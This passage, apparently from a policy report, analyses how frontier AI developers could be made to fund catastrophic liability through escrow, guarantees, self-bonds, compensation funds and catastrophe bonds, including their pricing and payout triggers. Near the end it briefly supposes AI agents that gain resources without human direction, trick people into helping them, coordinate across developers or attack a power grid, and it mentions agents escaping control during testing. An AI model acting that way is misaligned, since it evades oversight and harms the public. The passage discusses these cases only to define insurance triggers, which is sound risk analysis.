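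The escrow's main benefit for D's victims is protection against asset-stripping. Suppose D pays its shareholders $95 billion in dividends and share buybacks while the lawsuits over event A continue. Without an escrow, the victims can collect at most the remaining $5 billion. Creditors can sometimes recover such payments under fraudulent-transfer law, but they have to sue again and typically show that D was insolvent or meant to cheat them. If D's managers expected shareholders to keep the money, event A would cost D half what it should, so the escrow would also restore some deterrence.

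Escrow could also speed up payment, though it doesn't shorten the trial. Winning plaintiffs don't have to track down D's assets afterwards, and injured people could receive interim payments for medical bills that arrive long before a judgment.

### Guarantees from others, and D's own promise

D could avoid tying up $10 billion by paying someone else to guarantee the money. With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay when the victims' representative presents the documents listed in the letter. With a surety bond, a surety company pays if D fails to meet its obligation, and then usually has a right to recover the money from D. The table uses an invented fee of 2% a year for either guarantee. No market price exists for a guarantee of this kind.

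| Form of assurance | D's cost per year for $10 billion | Who pays if D fails | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escrow | $800 million | The account | It ties up capital |
| Letter of credit | $200 million | The bank | The bank may refuse to renew it |
| Surety bond | $200 million | The surety | The surety may dispute the claim or fail itself |
| Self-insurance | Nothing in advance | Nobody, beyond what is left of D | The promise fails when D does |

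The guarantees would cost D more if the bank or surety demanded collateral. With full cash collateral on the same terms as the escrow, D would pay the $200 million fee plus $800 million for the idle capital.

Finding a guarantor could be difficult too. American law requires coal companies to restore the land they mine and to provide assurance that they can pay for it. The US Government Accountability Office's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) found that regulators held about $10.2 billion of these assurances for the country's coal mines in 2017. D would need almost that much cover for event A. Some regulators also had trouble judging whether surety companies were financially sound, and found it hard to get more money from operators for unexpected costs such as long-term water treatment.

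Federal law also lets states accept "self-bonds" from coal mine operators, which are promises backed only by the operator's own finances. An operator qualifies if, among other things, it has an A credit rating, $20 million of fixed assets in the United States or a net worth of $10 million, according to EHS Daily Advisor. Its self-bonds cannot exceed 25% of its tangible net worth. If D had a tangible net worth of $100 billion, it could self-bond up to $25 billion under this limit, more than enough for event A, without setting any money aside.

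Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources all filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. They had pledged $2.3 billion in self-bonds, according to *Now is the time to end self bonding* by WORC, an advocacy group that opposes the practice. In 2016 the head of the federal mining regulator said of self-bonds, "There is no money behind that promise" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Regulator Vows Changes to Mine Cleanup Program*, 2016). The $2.3 billion was the amount at risk, not the public's final loss, because the companies reorganized and kept mining. Many states have since stopped accepting self-bonds, although some old ones remain in force, as Savage (2022) told a congressional committee. GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing them, but Congress had not done so by February 2026.

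The cost to the public is clearer in the case of benefits for miners with black lung disease. Some coal operators insured themselves against benefit claims and gave the Labor Department a small amount of collateral. GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2020) examined three that went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016. Their collateral totaled $27.4 million, about 3% of the estimated $865 million in benefits that a federal trust fund had to take over. The department had not estimated future claims when it set the collateral, and had not regularly checked whether the amount was still adequate.

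A developer could make self-insurance look more substantial by setting up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Trout would not let developers meet an insurance requirement with a captive that covers only its owner. A captive's money could still protect victims if the law barred the parent company from using it, but the captive would then be much like an escrow account.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear operators to provide financial assurance for the cost of dismantling their reactors, often through a trust outside their control. Its minimum for a large reactor is $105 million or $135 million in 1986 dollars, depending on the design, and operators adjust this for rising costs. They can build up the money while the plant earns revenue, which works because dismantling is a planned expense with a fairly predictable date. If D saved for event A over forty years,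 A could happen in the second year, before D had saved most of the money.

### When asset requirements keep out the wrong firms

A legislature could instead require developers to own a minimum amount without putting it in escrow. This would cost D nothing, because it already has $100 billion, but it would not stop D from paying the money to its shareholders later.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) models a rule that only people with enough assets may take part in a risky activity. People differ in their assets and in what they gain from the activity, and they decide whether to take part and how careful to be. The state can observe their assets but not their gains or their care. Each person's assets are fixed, so the requirement cannot make anyone more careful and works only by keeping the poorest people out.

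Excluding people who cannot fund the escrow account can help because the judgment-proof problem is worst for those with the fewest assets. But some of them would gain more than the expected harm, even at their low level of care, so excluding them is a loss to society. The state should therefore set a requirement above zero only if the average gain is smaller than the expected harm when nobody takes any care. If careless development raised the chance of event A to 3% a year, the expected harm would be $300 million, and a requirement would be worthwhile only if the average system earned less than that.

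Shavell also proved that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm. A firm with $9.9 billion already bears $99 million of event A's $100 million expected annual cost, so it has almost the right incentives. Excluding that firm with a $10 billion minimum would gain almost nothing and would lose any useful systems it might have built.

The cost of escrow can cause the same mistake. Suppose F could earn $700 million a year from a new system that benefits nobody else and creates the whole risk of event A. Society would gain $600 million a year from its release. But a $10 billion escrow would cost F $800 million a year, plus $100 million of expected liability, so F would drop the project. With a $5 billion escrow, those costs would fall to $400 million and $50 million, and F would go ahead. The smaller escrow would still stop F from releasing a system that earned only $60 million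 a year. Without an escrow, F would have released that system because it expected to pay just $10 million in damages.

Insurance can be a cheaper way to let good firms operate. If full cover for event A were priced at its expected loss, F would pay $100 million a year and would not need to have $10 billion. Shavell found that if insurers can observe how careful their clients are, the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement. If they can't, either may be better, because insured clients may take less care (moral hazard). Even paying the premium can make a client less careful, since someone with $200,000 who faces a $1 million liability and pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to lose.

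Unlike the people in Shavell's model, companies can raise capital, so a financial requirement excludes fewer worthwhile projects. The best requirement is therefore higher, though it would still tend to be below the full harm. Shavell also thought that financial requirements tend to be undesirable when the victims are a firm's own customers, who can refuse to buy a risky product or pay less for it. That objection doesn't apply to bystanders in a blackout.

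The case for excluding poor firms is stronger if care makes accidents smaller instead of rarer. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, changed Shavell's model in this way and found that completely banning judgment-proof people from the activity could be the best policy. D's position in event B suggests why. Even with a $10 billion escrow, an emergency shutdown system that cut the loss from $1 trillion to $500 billion would save D nothing, because D would lose its $100 billion at either level of loss.

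### What happens to the account in bankruptcy

When an American company files for bankruptcy, most lawsuits against it stop automatically, and its property becomes part of an estate for its creditors. Secured lenders can collect from their collateral first. Accident victims usually share what is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors.

Suppose event A drives away D's customers, and D files for bankruptcy with $100 billion of assets and $300 billion of debt to cloud companies and other unsecured creditors. The victims' $10 billion claim brings the total to $310 billion, so they receive about $3.2 billion before bankruptcy costs. If $10 billion is in a properly designed escrow account, the victims can receive all of it, and the other creditors share the remaining $90 billion. For a developer with large debts, this may be the best reason to require escrow.

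The account survives because the estate acquires only the rights that D had. If D gave up the money irrevocably and can recover only what remains after valid claims, the estate gets only the right to that remainder. In *In re Newcomb* (1984), a federal appeals court treated escrowed money as transferred when the account was set up, which left the debtor with a contingent interest.

A bankruptcy trustee can often recover money that a company transferred to existing creditors in the 90 days before it filed. If D funded the escrow after event A and went bankrupt two months later, the other creditors could try to undo the transfer. Depositing the money before any harm avoids this problem because D does not yet owe the victims anything.

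A badly worded escrow agreement can also fail to protect victims if D goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy law generally doesn't enforce clauses that take away a company's property because it has gone bankrupt, so the agreement should give victims their rights from the first day, not only if D fails. It should also let them claim directly from the account, since they might otherwise need the bankruptcy court's permission to continue suing D. A letter of credit has an advantage because the bank pays with its own money, which isn't part of D's estate.

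Other parties may still try to claim the money. *Bankruptcy Cases Filed by Tobacco Companies*, a list from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), includes a federal case in Virginia over the forfeiture of an escrow account that a tobacco company held for the states. A federal AI statute could expressly give victims priority over the government if D's assets are forfeited. A state could adopt the same rule for its own agencies but could not override federal forfeiture or bankruptcy law.

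### Funds and deposits proposed for AI

Very few proposals to set money aside for AI harm are designed for catastrophes. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment standard for jobs done by AI agents. If an agent prepares a slide presentation, the customer's fee stays in escrow until someone checks the work. If the agent trades currency with the customer's money, the provider may also have to post collateral, and an underwriter can agree to reimburse losses. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell services for agent transactions. The standard protects customers who agreed to a transaction, so it would not compensate a stranger who lost power because of D's agent.

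*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a liability bond as part of a system in which the people affected by an agent decide whether it may keep running. Those people contribute a special currency for or against the agent, and the result determines how much computing power it receives. The company that runs the agent puts up the bond, and the size of the bond signals how confident the company is. But the researchers exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their model because they consider a market inappropriate for it, and they rely on a separate safety limit for such harm.

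*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) is an older proposal, and the closest to a general compensation fund. It would require AI companies to pay into funds modelled on the schemes that protect bank depositors. Riskier companies would pay more, and each industry would have its own fund. Victims could apply when a lawsuit was too expensive or was hopeless, for example because nobody could have foreseen the harm. If they accepted an award, they would give up their right to sue. The proposal draws on the legal scholar Pearl's plan for victims of self-driving car crashes. That plan would tax both buyers and sellers of the cars and cover only deaths and injuries.

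Erdélyi and Erdélyi want companies to pay in advance, partly so that the money is available when victims need it. They called it "a highly remote possibility" that an AI crisis would exhaust the funds, but added that this could change. Their proposal predates the most capable models by several years. Event A would exhaust a fund that charged D only its expected damages. At $100 million a year and 4% interest, the fund would take 41 years to reach $10 billion, with about a one in three chance of event A happening before then. Ten developers with the same risk could reach $10 billion in less than nine years, but at least one of them would probably cause an accident of that size first.

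## How an AI catastrophe bond is built and priced

A compensation fund that charged D only its expected damages would take decades to save $10 billion, but investors could put up money on the first day. Insurers have used catastrophe bonds to raise money from investors for hurricanes and earthquakes since the mid-1990s.

### Where the money goes

Suppose D wants $500 million of protection against event A for three years. D is the sponsor, the party that the bond protects and that pays for the protection.

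1. D's bankers set up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to issue the bond, often in Bermuda. The vehicle promises to pay up to $500 million if event A happens.
2. The vehicle sells $500 million of notes to investors and puts the cash in a trust account, which holds Treasury bills as collateral.
3. D pays the vehicle a premium, which the market calls the spread. At 5%, that is $25 million a year. If the Treasury bills earn 4%, the vehicle can pay investors a coupon of 9%.
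4. If three years pass without event A, the investors get their $500 million back. If event A happens, the trustee releases the money to pay for losses, and the investors lose it.

The expected loss of a bond is the average share of principal that investors lose in a year. Here it is 1%, because event A has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost investors all their principal.

The recipient of the payout and the timing of the premiums matter more for D than for an ordinary sponsor. Catastrophe bonds normally pay the sponsor, which is usually an insurer that owes the money to its policyholders. If D went bankrupt after event A with $310 billion of unsecured claims against it, as in the earlier example, the victims would hold only $10 billion of those claims, so they would receive about $16 million of a $500 million payment that went into D's general assets. The vehicle should therefore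 pay an independent trustee for the victims. D should also pay its premiums in advance, since the cover might otherwise lapse if D went bankrupt and stopped paying.

### Why full collateral is safe and expensive

With an ordinary insurance policy, accident victims depend on the insurer staying solvent through the disaster that caused their claims. A catastrophe bond removes that risk because investors put the whole sum in trust beforehand, so their later bankruptcy would not affect the payout.

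The collateral itself has to be safe, however. In 2008 four catastrophe bonds ran into trouble when Lehman Brothers failed. Their collateral was partly invested in risky assets, and they relied on Lehman to make up any shortfall. Sponsors have since favored Treasury money market funds and similar assets.

The disadvantage is that each dollar of collateral can support only one dollar of cover. Suppose ten companies each want $500 million of protection against independent disasters, each with a 2% chance of happening in a given year. Ten separate bonds would need $5 billion of collateral. An insurer covering all ten would expect to pay $100 million a year, and with $1 billion it could pay every claim in more than 99.9% of years. The bonds cost more because investors want a return on the extra $4 billion.

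*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that catastrophe bonds are expensive because they are fully collateralized, and that they provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. They might provide a larger share of AI cover, because an insurer whose ten clients could all suffer disasters at once would also need close to $5 billion.

### What investors charge in 2026

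The catastrophe bond market passed $66 billion outstanding for the first time in November 2026, and sponsors had issued more than $20 billion that year by then (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026*). Nearly all of the market covers natural disasters.

Investors compare prices using the multiple, which is the spread divided by the expected loss. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) gives an average spread of 6.63% for bonds issued between April and June, which was 3.74 percentage points above the expected loss. The expected loss was therefore 2.89%, and the average multiple was 2.29. Sponsors were paying a little more than twice what they could expect to get back. Prices were low by recent standards. The average multiple had been 3.14 a year earlier and 4.82 in the second quarter of 2023.

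Protection against rarer disasters costs more relative to the expected loss. The riskiest notes of the quarter, from the vehicle Hestia Re, had an expected loss of 13.09% and paid a spread of 26%, about twice as much. Some notes with an expected loss below 1% paid more than ten times theirs. Event B has an expected loss of only 0.1%, so if investors demanded even the lowest spread of the quarter, 1.95%, D would pay almost twenty times the expected loss to cover it.

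### Reti and Weil's proposal

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, by Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil (AI Frontiers, January 2026), applies this structure to frontier developers. Reti and Weil would let developers sponsor bonds voluntarily, but suggest that regulators could also require a minimum amount of cover for a license. The spread would include a surcharge based on each developer's safety practices, and the trigger could be a court award, a measurable event or total losses across the industry.

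Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year. They say that multiples have historically been about 2 to 5, with higher ones for new or poorly modeled risks, and choose 4 to 6 for AI. They then calculate what developers would pay each year as a share of the collateral:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

Reti and Weil estimate the available cover by assuming that five developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) each pay about $10 million a year. They consider this plausible because frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. The combined $50 million a year would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. They treat this as a minimum and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required cover, more companies joined and investors gained confidence.

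The formula counts the expected loss twice. The market defines the multiple as the spread divided by the expected loss, so a multiple of 4 to 6 and an expected loss of 2% give a spread of 8% to 12%. That spread already compensates investors for the expected loss, but the formula adds another 2%. The resulting payment of 10% to 14% is a multiple of 5 to 7. Correcting the formula makes the proposal look slightly better, because the same premiums buy more protection.

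| Pricing assumption, with a 2% expected loss | Spread | Cover for $50 million a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reti and Weil's formula | 10% to 14% | $357 million to $500 million |
| Their multiples, market definition | 8% to 12% | $417 million to $625 million |
| Average multiple in the second quarter of 2026 | 4.58% | $1.09 billion |

The last row is too optimistic for a new risk with no loss history. The 2% is a guess. If the true figure were 4%, a spread of 10% would be a multiple of only 2.5, and investors who discovered this would want a much higher spread.

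A $500 million issue is realistic for this market, where the average deal in the second quarter was $236 million and State Farm raised $1.5 billion. But it would cover only 5% of event A and 0.05% of event B. Even $5 billion would cover only half of event A and 0.5% of event B. Insurers that specialize in AI estimate that the biggest developers' potential liabilities already run into tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times.

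If a single vehicle held the first $500 million, the five developers would also share that money, and an accident at D could leave none of it for the other four. Separate vehicles would give each developer about $100 million of cover.

D seems to have little reason to buy that voluntarily. It would pay $10 million a year for protection with an expected payout of $2 million, and $100 million is only a thousandth of its assets. D might still sponsor a small bond to reassure regulators or shareholders, but only a legal requirement is likely to produce billions of dollars of cover.

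D could meet such a requirement more cheaply with a bond than with escrow. A $10 billion escrow account would cost D $800 million a year in lost returns, and D would still lose the $10 billion if event A happened. If investors accepted that event A has a 1% annual chance and charged four to six times the expected loss, a $10 billion bond would cost D $400 million to $600 million a year, and the investors would bear the loss if the event happened. If they put the chance at 2%, the bond would cost $800 million to $1.2 billion a year. D would also have to sell bonds worth 15% of all the catastrophe bonds now outstanding. The $900 billion that event B leaves unpaid is nearly fourteen times the whole market.

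### Who would buy the bonds?

Pension funds and other institutions like catastrophe bonds partly because a hurricane in Florida has little effect on the rest of their investments. Swiss Re's index of these bonds returned an average of 7.7% a year from February 2002 to March 2026, according to Moneycab's *Markt für Katastrophenanleihen steuert laut Studie auf erneutes Rekordjahr zu* (2026), which also mentions their low correlation with traditional assets.

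Bonds that cover AI disasters would probably lack this advantage. If one of D's agents shut down a power grid, investors would expect new regulation, lawsuits and lost customers across the industry, and technology shares would fall. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the top AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch, and warn that a catastrophic AI failure could set off a violent market correction. A pension fund with large holdings of American shares would lose money on the bond just as the rest of its portfolio fell, so it would want a higher spread.

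Reti and Weil acknowledge the problem and suggest that investors could hedge by collecting the income from AI catastrophe bonds while betting against technology shares. This hedge could cost more than the bonds earn. For example, a fund that buys $100 million of notes with a spread of 10% and an expected loss of 2% earns, on average, $8 million a year more than it would on Treasury bills. If the fund expects technology shares to fall by 30% after an AI disaster, it must sell $333 million of shares short (borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less) to offset the loss of its $100 million. If technology shares return an average of five percentage points a year more than cash, the short position costs about $16.7 million a year, and the fund ends up earning $8.7 million a year less than it would on Treasury bills.

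This fund would need a spread of almost 19% to break even, and at that price $50 million of premiums would buy only about $270 million of cover. With a smaller hedge, shorting $100 million of shares, the fund would keep $3 million a year but recover only $30 million of its $100 million loss. Put options, which pay when shares fall below a set price, would limit what the fund could lose on the hedge, but it would have to pay for protection against every kind of crash.

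The hedge could also fail because of timing. If the trigger depended on a court award, shares might collapse in the week of the accident and recover long before investors lost their principal. The hedge could also fail if only D was at fault, because its rivals' shares might rise.

The strategy makes more sense for a hedge fund that already wants to bet against AI companies, since income from the bonds would help it wait for prices to fall. There may be enough such funds to buy $500 million of notes. For tens of billions, D would need investors with ordinary portfolios, for whom the correlation matters most.

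Reti and Weil argue that even a failed sale would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators assumed. But investors who thought a disaster unlikely might still refuse the notes because of the correlation or an unclear trigger. The price in a successful sale would also be ambiguous, since a spread of 10% could mean a 2% risk with a multiple of 5 or a 4% risk with a multiple of 2.5. Trout and colleagues, including Weil, say that the bonds' complexity and developers' private knowledge would limit what investors could learn from prices. Somebody would still have to do an expensive risk assessment before the sale.

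### Legal obstacles

A vehicle that accepts premiums to cover D's liability is doing insurance business and generally needs a license. Bermuda licenses special purpose insurers on condition that they fully fund their obligations, but a Bermuda license does not make the vehicle a licensed insurer in D's home state. American companies can often buy cover directly from a foreign insurer, but they may owe state tax on the premium and a 4% federal excise tax. A statute that made insurance compulsory might also require the policy to come from an approved insurer. D's bond would then not count unless the legislature allowed it.

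The usual solution is to put a licensed insurer between D and the investors. D would buy an ordinary liability policy from the insurer, which would then sponsor the bond to cover its own risk. The federal tax on premiums for foreign reinsurance is only 1%. Credit Suisse used this structure in 2016 to protect itself against operational losses such as unauthorized trading. It bought a policy from Zurich, and a vehicle called Operational Re raised 220 million Swiss francs from investors to cover Zurich. The insurer would charge a fee and need the bond to pay whenever the policy did. Otherwise it could owe D's victims $500 million and receive nothing from the investors.

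D could also sponsor a bond directly, without an insurer in between, as Oriental Land, which runs Tokyo Disneyland, did for earthquakes in 1999. Payment depended on the earthquake's size and location, so the company did not have to prove a loss. In the United States, regulators might classify such a contract as a swap, a type of derivative, because their 2012 test for insurance requires, among other things, that the buyer prove a loss and collect no more than that loss. The vehicle and its managers could then come under the rules for commodities trading. A contract that required proof of loss would more closely resemble insurance but could pay more slowly.

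The notes are securities, so sponsors usually sell them under Rule 144A to avoid registering a public offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The rule limits American buyers to large institutions, generally those with at least $100 million of securities. The vehicle also needs an exemption from the rules for investment companies because it holds a portfolio of Treasury bills. Lawyers do this work routinely for hurricane bonds, and it is not much harder for AI bonds.

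Disclosure is a bigger difficulty, because antifraud law applies to these private sales too. An insurer that sponsors a hurricane bond knows little about the weather that investors can't find out, whereas D knows which safety tests its models failed. Investors would want to know about a record like OpenAI's of losing control of agents during testing before they bought. If D left such a record out of the offering documents, investors could sue for fraud, and the vehicle might have grounds to refuse payment when victims needed the money.

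Once D's shares were publicly traded, investors told confidentially about a dangerous test result could not lawfully use it to sell the shares short, so they would lose their most direct hedge. Reti and Weil want developers to publish their risk measures and submit to outside audits, which would help both kinds of investor. D might object that some of the findings would also help attackers.

### Data-center bonds are a different product

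Several 2026 announcements about AI and catastrophe bonds concern buildings. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* summarizes a *Financial Times* report that insurers were considering bonds to provide up to $1 billion of cover for one data center or a group of them, mainly against earthquakes and hurricanes. Lenders prompted the idea because they could not get enough insurance for projects costing tens of billions of dollars. Insurers were planning separate investment structures for cyberattacks and business interruption.

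If a hurricane flooded D's data center, a bond like this would help pay for the ruined chips. It would pay nothing to people who lost power because D's agent had attacked a grid. The two products could also compete for investors' money. Brad Adderley, a lawyer at Appleby who works on catastrophe bonds, said in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026) that investors might provide up to half of the protection for data centers but could not provide all of it. In October he was still unsure when this business would reach the market. Luca Albertini of the fund manager Leadenhall argued that using investors' capital for cyber, AI and data-center risks requires the right fund structures (Willard, 2026, *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires right fund structures*).

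No AI developer appears to have sponsored a bond for its liability to the public. Artemis lists the risks covered by new bonds in the first half of 2026, and AI liability is not among them. Some of the risks are unidentified, however. A $67.5 million bond for the insurer AXA XL, which Artemis recorded under unknown property risks, turned out to be the first to cover terrorism in the United States, according to *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond* (Evans, 2026). Excluding that bond, only about $19 million of the second quarter's issues covered unidentified risks, far too little to include a significant AI deal.

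The terrorism bond shows that investors will sometimes accept a new risk that depends on human behavior, at least in small amounts. Cyber bonds are a closer comparison, and they already expose investors to attacks carried out with AI. In July, the investment manager Man Group said the structure of existing cyber bonds should help them withstand the turbulence around Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). These bonds protect insurers against claims from their own cyber policyholders, so a stranger harmed by D's agent could not rely on them.

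Catastrophe bonds have occasionally covered liability. In 2005 Oil Casualty Insurance, a Bermuda insurer owned by energy companies, raised $405 million through a vehicle called Avalon Re to cover claims from industrial accidents. Few sponsors have followed it. Liability claims can take years to settle, and investors may have to leave their money in the trust until then. In 2025 Adderley worked on four or five deals for investors to share in insurers' liability business, but only two reached the market. He blamed the time the deals took to arrange and uncertainty about the worst losses.

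## Choosing the event that triggers a bond payment

A liability bond's trigger is the event or measurement defined in the contract that makes the bond pay. If the trigger is the damages D owes, nobody knows whether the bond will pay until the courts have finished, so investors may wait years for their money. If the trigger is something quick to measure, such as the length of a power cut, investors and victims find out within weeks, but the measurement may not match the harm.

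### Four triggers for one blackout

*Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024), a report for the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, distinguishes four types of trigger. Suppose D sponsors a three-year, $500 million bond, and in the second year a user turns D's agent against a power grid. The blackout costs $10 billion, as in event A. The waiting times in the table are rough guesses.

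| Trigger | What it measures | Who measures it | Wait for money | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor's loss | Damages D owes after judgments and settlements | Courts and a claims reviewer | Years | The law excludes much of the harm |
| Measured event | Customers without power, hours of outage, and the involvement of D's agent | Grid operators and a technical investigator | Weeks, if the evidence is clear | The harm takes a form that the contract does not measure |
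| Industry loss index | Insurers' total losses from AI incidents | A firm that collects claims data | Months | Much of the harm is uninsured |
| Modelled loss | Facts about the outage, run through an agreed model | A modelling firm | Weeks or months | The model is wrong |

A sponsor's-loss trigger, which insurers call an indemnity trigger, depends on how much D has to pay. Suppose the bond starts paying once D owes more than $5 billion. Most of the $10 billion is lost sales and wages, which courts usually refuse to compensate, so the victims might win only $2 billion and the investors would keep their money. A $1 billion threshold would avoid this. But investors would then cover the next $500 million D owes, and D could settle generously at their expense, so they would probably demand a say in any settlement.

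A measured-event, or parametric, trigger depends on a physical or technical reading instead of anyone's losses. The contract might require that at least a million customers lose power for 48 hours, which grid operators can check from their own records. Insurers already sell similar cover for cloud outages, such as the product described in *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix* (Willard, 2026). But storms cause blackouts too, so D's contract would also need to require that D's agent was involved, which no instrument measures. The bond would pay nothing if the agent instead scrambled banks' payment records, causing $10 billion of damage but no blackout.

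An industry loss index adds up insurers' losses from one kind of disaster. A bond tied to an AI version might pay once those losses passed $5 billion in a year. If insurance covered a fifth of the blackout's losses, the index would reach only $2 billion and the bond would not pay. Insurers that exclude AI from business policies would lower the index further without reducing the harm. In their AI Frontiers article, Reti and Weil note that an index avoids disputes over which company was responsible. However, it could weaken each developer's incentive to be careful, because developers would share the cost of one another's failures, and an accident at E could use up D's cover.

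With a modelled-loss trigger, a modelling firm would enter the substations affected and the hours without power into a computer model chosen in advance. The bond would pay if the model's estimate exceeded $5 billion, and the estimate could include lost sales that a court would ignore. The contract would have to specify the model's version as well as the firm, because models change. According to Pain, some early cyber models put American insured losses in a once-in-a-century year at more than 550% of premiums, while the latest versions of the three leading models put them below 300%.

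Modellers have even less data on AI disasters. Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government should require insurers to price hypothetical AI disasters, as it has done for terrorist attacks. That would give modellers common scenarios, but no loss records to check them against.

### When the harm happens and the bond does not pay

Basis risk is the risk that the trigger and the real loss do not match, so that a bond pays too little, too much or nothing. Suppose a technical trigger detects only 60% of events like A, and also has a 0.5% chance each year of going off when nothing serious has happened. D's bond would then pay victims an average of $3 million a year, instead of the $5 million it would pay with a perfect trigger. Investors would expect to lose 1.1% of their principal a year instead of 1%, so at a price of five times the expected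 loss, D's annual cost would rise from $25 million to $27.5 million.

If the bond failed to pay after event A, D could cover the missing payment from its own assets. D would have no assets left after event B, so the victims would bear any loss the bond didn't cover.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds are the best-known case. In July 2017 the Bank arranged up to $425 million of cover for the world's poorest countries, $320 million of it through bonds and the rest through similar contracts with insurers. An Ebola outbreak that began in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The bonds paid nothing because too few people died in a second country, though a separate cash fund sent $50 million.

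COVID-19 did trigger the bonds, but slowly. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), a coronavirus outbreak had to meet all these conditions:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since it began;
- the running total of cases had reached 250, and 250 people had died in countries eligible for the Bank's lending;
- more than one country had recorded at least 20 deaths;
- confirmed cases made up more than 20% of the total;
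- cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially.

The outbreak began in China on 31 December 2019, according to Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds*, so the 12-week rule alone prevented any payment until late March. An early check found that the outbreak did not yet qualify. Bondholders had disagreed about the result beforehand, even though the formula was published. Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank* reports that one asset manager's calculations pointed to a payout, while another investor doubted that growth was fast enough.

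Cases first met the growth condition on 31 March 2020. AIR Worldwide, the independent firm that did the calculations, also needed the following week's data and reported the result on 17 April. On 27 April the fund's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries. They had received all of the money by 30 September, nine months after the outbreak began.

That was the maximum payout for a coronavirus. The larger class of cover, worth $275 million, was mainly for influenza and paid only a sixth of its value for a coronavirus. The smaller class paid its full $150 million.

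Dirk Schmelzer of Plenum Investments, which owned some of the bonds, said the deal had worked well for investors but conceded that it had not provided fast funding, according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million*. Many poor countries also lacked the tests to prove they had cases. The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, 0.62% of the world total, when the outbreak met the last condition. By that count, the money came early in their epidemics, but the count is doubtful because tests were scarce. The Bank did not renew the cover when it expired in July 2020.

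A waiting period protects investors from paying for outbreaks that die out early. It would work poorly for D's bond because most of the harm from a blackout happens within days.

### What the CrowdStrike outage tested

Between November 2023 and September 2024, five insurers issued seven cyber catastrophe bonds worth about $800 million, according to Pain. Five of the bonds, worth $735 million, had triggers based on the sponsor's own losses. Swiss Re's $50 million bond used an industry index. Hannover Re's bond would pay if outages at major American cloud providers lasted long enough, but it raised only $13.75 million.

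On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Two bonds, of $140 million and $160 million, protected the insurer Beazley. Artemis believed that together they covered Beazley's losses between $500 million and $800 million, in which case a loss of $650 million would have cost investors half their principal. Artemis reported that analysts at the bank Berenberg estimated Beazley's loss at $80 million to $120 million. The bonds' prices did not move at first, according to Artemis' *CrowdStrike outage*. In August Beazley said that the event had not changed its outlook for the year.

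The bonds held up because the insured loss was small, so the event did little to test their wording. Pain reports that some investors had not realised that an accident, and not just an attack, could trigger a payment. Estimates of insurers' total losses also varied widely. Artemis lists one of $400 million to $1.5 billion and another of $540 million to $1.08 billion. If a bond had used an index with a threshold of $1 billion, investors could not have known from either estimate whether they had lost their money.

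The outage also did far more harm than an insured-loss index would record. According to PYMNTS's *Cyber Insurers Escape Impact of CrowdStrike Outage*, insurers were likely to pay less than 20% of the estimated $5.4 billion lost by Fortune 500 companies, partly because most policies start paying only about eight hours into an incident.

The market has since slowed. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) reported in September that no sponsor had issued a cyber bond under Rule 144A so far that year, and attributed this to conditions in the wider insurance market.

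### Why AI harm is harder to measure than a storm

In May 2026 Leung and colleagues concluded that catastrophe bonds for failures of widely used AI models did not exist because "there is no accepted parametric trigger". A hurricane comes from outside the insurance market and does more damage as its wind speed rises, but a model failure has no comparable measure of severity. The researchers considered using a provider's outage, its withdrawal of a faulty version or its suspension of a model as triggers, but these events may have little connection with insured losses.

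They address a single failure that hits many insurers' clients. D's liability to strangers is an even harder case because someone has to connect the harm to D. The missing trigger is probably only part of the explanation, since D also has little reason to buy a bond voluntarily. But the small Hannover Re deal suggests that investors will accept a technical trigger when the event is as simple as a cloud outage.

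Misbehaviour by an AI agent is harder to define as a trigger. Reti and Weil give the example of an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without human direction, which could be measured. Readers of AI Frontiers asked what would happen if the money sat in an account under a human's name, if the system had tricked someone into helping it, or if models from several developers had worked together. An agent could also black out a power grid without acquiring any resources, and this trigger would not release a payment.

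A looser trigger would make the bond pay too often. If D's bond paid whenever its agents broke into an outside computer system, an incident like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would release $500 million, even though the harm would be far smaller than in event A.

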